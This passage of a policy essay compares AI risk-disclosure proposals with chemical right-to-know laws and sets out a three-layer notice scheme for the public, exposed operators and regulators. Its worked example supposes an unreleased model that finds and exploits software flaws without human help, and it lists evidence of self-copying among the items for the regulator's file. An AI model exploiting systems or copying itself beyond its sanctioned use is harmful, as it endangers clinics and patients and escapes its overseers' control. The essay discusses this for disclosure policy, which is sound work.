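Defenders can also benefit from disclosure more quickly. A software maker that learns of a flaw may be able to fix it within days, while a factory could take years to stop using chlorine. Computer security specialists have long disagreed about whether hiding how a system works protects it. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) finds many of the same arguments in the debate about AI transparency, along with some problems that are new to AI.

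Developers can usually publish the fact that a model has a dangerous ability while withholding the method of using it. They could often publish the details later, because a flaw is much less useful to attackers once most people have installed the fix. The restrictions on access to worst-case distances for chemical plants have no end date.

### What AI proposals have borrowed

Writers on AI have drawn on several kinds of industrial and financial regulation, but they seem to have borrowed very little from EPCRA's notice rules.

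*What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* is the closest to the chemical record. Its main proposal is to separate judging how dangerous a model is from deciding whether to accept the danger. Developers now do both, so a commercial decision to release a model can look like a scientific conclusion. The essay also quotes the risk communication expert Peter Sandman, who defined risk as "hazard + outrage". He used "hazard" to mean the size and probability of harm, and "outrage" to mean what ordinary people object to. Regulators who ignore the outrage lose the public's trust even when their hazard estimates are right.

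The essay acknowledges limits to the analogy. The number of chemicals is fairly limited, while new models keep appearing, and restricting systems that produce text raises free-speech problems that restricting chemicals doesn't. Required notices could also raise free-speech problems, because experts disagree about the probability of severe harm from AI. A developer forced to warn about that harm could make much the same First Amendment argument that defeated the acrylamide warning.

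Kolt and colleagues propose a more detailed scheme in which developers would report risks, incidents and safeguards to government bodies, independent experts and other participating developers. Only government would receive information about training and commercial plans. The public would receive none of these reports, so the scheme is not a right-to-know law, but it is a useful guide to what officials and experts need.

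Strauss and O'Reilly prefer securities law. They would make companies report serious AI incidents to investors when they happen, including major outages and important changes to safeguards. The test would be materiality, meaning whether an investor would care. This test is clearer than an abstract capability threshold, but it could miss harm to people who don't use the product. If an attack cost a hospital $20 million, the loss would equal only 0.1% of the revenue of a developer that earned $20 billion, and the developer might not have to pay for it.

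Better rules could also take a long time to develop. Mary Graham warns in *Disclosure Dilemmas* that disclosure can take years or decades to make products safer. The American securities laws of the 1930s at first lacked standardised reports and did not cover railways and banks. They improved because investors and accountants came to depend on the figures, and because Congress strengthened the rules after successive crises. AI companies could release many generations of models over years or decades, and the people a model might harm have no profession like accountancy that depends on the disclosures.

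*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines laws that make developers describe their training data. It finds that the required disclosures often don't match the laws' aims, that regulators have few ways to check them, and that disclosure may not change what companies do. Outsiders can learn very little about a model's training data from the finished model, whereas the EPA could put an air monitor near a factory. Claims about a model's hacking ability should be easier to check, but only for testers who have the model without its safeguards.

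*Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, a law review article, finds the most promise in disclosure rules that work through a legal mechanism. Under the "Hot Spots" law, for example, a facility that exceeds a certain risk must reduce it as well as send letters. An AI law could similarly require specific safeguards once a model crosses a threshold, instead of relying on those the company chooses.

### Notice in place of prevention

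Notice might make people less safe if legislators settled for it instead of preventing the harm. A Stanford Law School article criticises SB 53 because it requires companies to describe their precautions but not to prove that they work. The article says such a law would not have prevented Chernobyl but would have created "an appearance of regulatory oversight". California's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have banned the release of models that failed defined safety tests, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

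Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, makes a similar complaint in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*. SB 53 doesn't require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk that it finds in a model already in use. A company can also drop a promise from its framework by publishing a new version.

Defenders of SB 53 can reply that it didn't replace a stronger law, because SB 1047 had already failed. Meehan observes that few other policies are as likely to attract support from both parties, so the alternative to a disclosure law may often be no law. This is a good argument for passing one, but it becomes weaker in later years, when legislators may feel they have already dealt with the problem.

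Disclosure of chemical hazards did not always prevent stricter rules. Five years after passing its "Hot Spots" law, California amended it to require risk reduction, and Congress tightened control of toxic air pollution a year after the public first saw the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) figures. These examples don't prove that disclosure led to the later rules.

Governments can also prevent harm without notifying the public. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) reported in August that the Trump administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Blocking a dangerous model may protect people better than telling them about it, but unless officials publish their reasons, nobody outside government can judge whether they blocked the right models.

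People may also mistake notice for consent. A customer who reads a warning and buys the product anyway has arguably accepted the risk. A developer could try the same argument against a clinic that read the developer's announcement and kept its computers online.

The argument is much weaker against non-users, because consent requires a realistic chance to refuse. People who stayed near the Bhopal plant because they couldn't afford a ride had not agreed to its restart. A clinic's patients have even less choice, since most don't know what software it uses. Even if the clinic carelessly ignored a clear instruction, its patients did not agree to that.

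Notice may help injured people hold a company responsible. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that secrecy about safety measures makes it hard to establish who is liable for harm. A dated notice would show what the developer knew and when. Because that record could be used against them, developers may ask for legal protection in return for reporting, and Kolt and colleagues suggest some protections. A narrow protection could encourage honest reports, but if it also covered the harm itself, a company could escape liability just by announcing the danger. A notice law should state explicitly that a warning doesn't count as permission.

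### A notice in three layers

Suppose a developer tests a new, unreleased model. The model finds unknown flaws in common software and exploits them without human help, an ability that the developer's framework classifies as severe. One of the flaws is in a remote-access program that thousands of clinics use.

The public, the clinics and the regulator need different information from the developer. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (2023) notes that groups with different expertise need different explanations, and that too much disclosure can overload people and lower their trust. The tiers that Kolt and colleagues propose are a good basis for the most detailed layer, and experience with chemical right-to-know laws suggests adding two simpler ones. No current law requires this three-layer arrangement.

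| | General public | Operators of exposed systems | Regulator and cleared reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | What the model can do, whether anyone outside the company can use it, and what to do now | Affected software, repairs, deadlines, signs of a break-in and a telephone number | Full test results, flaws found, safeguards and their failures, and who has access |
| Trigger | Confirmed crossing of the threshold, once operators have their instructions, and always before outside release | A repair or temporary protection is ready, or 14 days have passed | First credible sign that the model may cross the threshold; update within 24 hours of confirmation |
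| What it leaves out | Product names, test methods and unrepaired flaws | Working attack code and the instructions given to the model | The model's weights, and trade secrets that don't affect the danger |
| Who checks the omissions | The cleared reviewer | The regulator and the software maker | The regulator, which can inspect the rest at the company's offices |

The public notice could be very short:

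> A company has built but not released an AI model that can break into some computer systems without human help. We do not know how likely an attack is. Turn on automatic updates for your phone and computer, and keep a paper list of your medicines and important phone numbers. We have sent separate instructions to hospitals and other services. We have left out the names of affected products to give their makers time to fix them. We will update this notice on 1 April.

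A government office should write this notice, as the air district does for the "Hot Spots" letter. The developer would then have less chance to turn it into an advertisement, and the First Amendment objection to compelled speech would largely disappear. The office could publish the notice online and send it to news organisations, to reach more people than the developer's website would. It shouldn't use emergency phone alerts, since most people wouldn't need to act urgently on the notice.

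The clinics should get their instructions through the software maker, which knows many of its customers, and through health authorities when the maker can't reach them. The instructions hardly need to mention AI. A clinic manager needs to know which versions are affected, how to install the patch, and that she should disconnect the program if she can't install it by Friday. The deadline matters because attackers can study a patch to work out what the flaw was.

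The software maker must be the first to learn about the flaw after the developer and the regulator, or there may be no repair to send to the clinics. If the maker hasn't finished the repair after 14 days, the clinics should still get advice on protecting themselves. The 14-day limit is a compromise between giving the maker time to work and limiting how long the clinics are exposed without knowing it.

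The regulator's file would include much of what Kolt and colleagues list for cybersecurity, such as the results of attempted break-ins, any theft of model weights, and evidence that the model can write malicious software or copy itself. They say government recipients need technical skill, independence, the power to act and the ability to keep the material secure. A small state office might lack several of these, in which case sending it a file describing unrepaired flaws could create a new danger. It might be better for the office's staff to read the file at a national cybersecurity agency.

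Somebody other than the developer must check what the public can't see. Anthropic has proposed that companies briefly identify and justify each redaction in the published version. Readers would then know that something was missing, but they would still have to trust the company's reason. In this example, the regulator chooses and pays an outside expert who is cleared to read the secret material. The expert might report that ten of the developer's 12 redactions were justified and that the developer must restore the other two passages. Each justified redaction would expire on a set date, such as 90 days after the repair became available.

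The regulator might hide things too, perhaps because it approved the model. An inspector general or a legislative committee with the same clearance could check what it leaves out.

Anthropic's proposal would also give companies 30 days to correct a violation. That is reasonable for a missing paragraph in a framework, but it would ruin a notice like this one. A developer could tell the clinics a month late and face no penalty, much like the manufacturer in *Steel Co.*

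If a rival's model crossed the same threshold in May, the regulator would need a full new file. The clinics would hear about it only if they had something new to do, and the government office could add a line to the existing public notice.

This design is an inference from the record on chemical hazards, but the part meant for clinics would be easy to test. Researchers could randomly assign 400 clinics to receive one of two versions of the instructions, 200 for each, and count how many in each group installed the repair within a week. If about half usually did so, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than ten percentage points between the groups. The public notice would be harder to judge because most of its readers have little to do in response.
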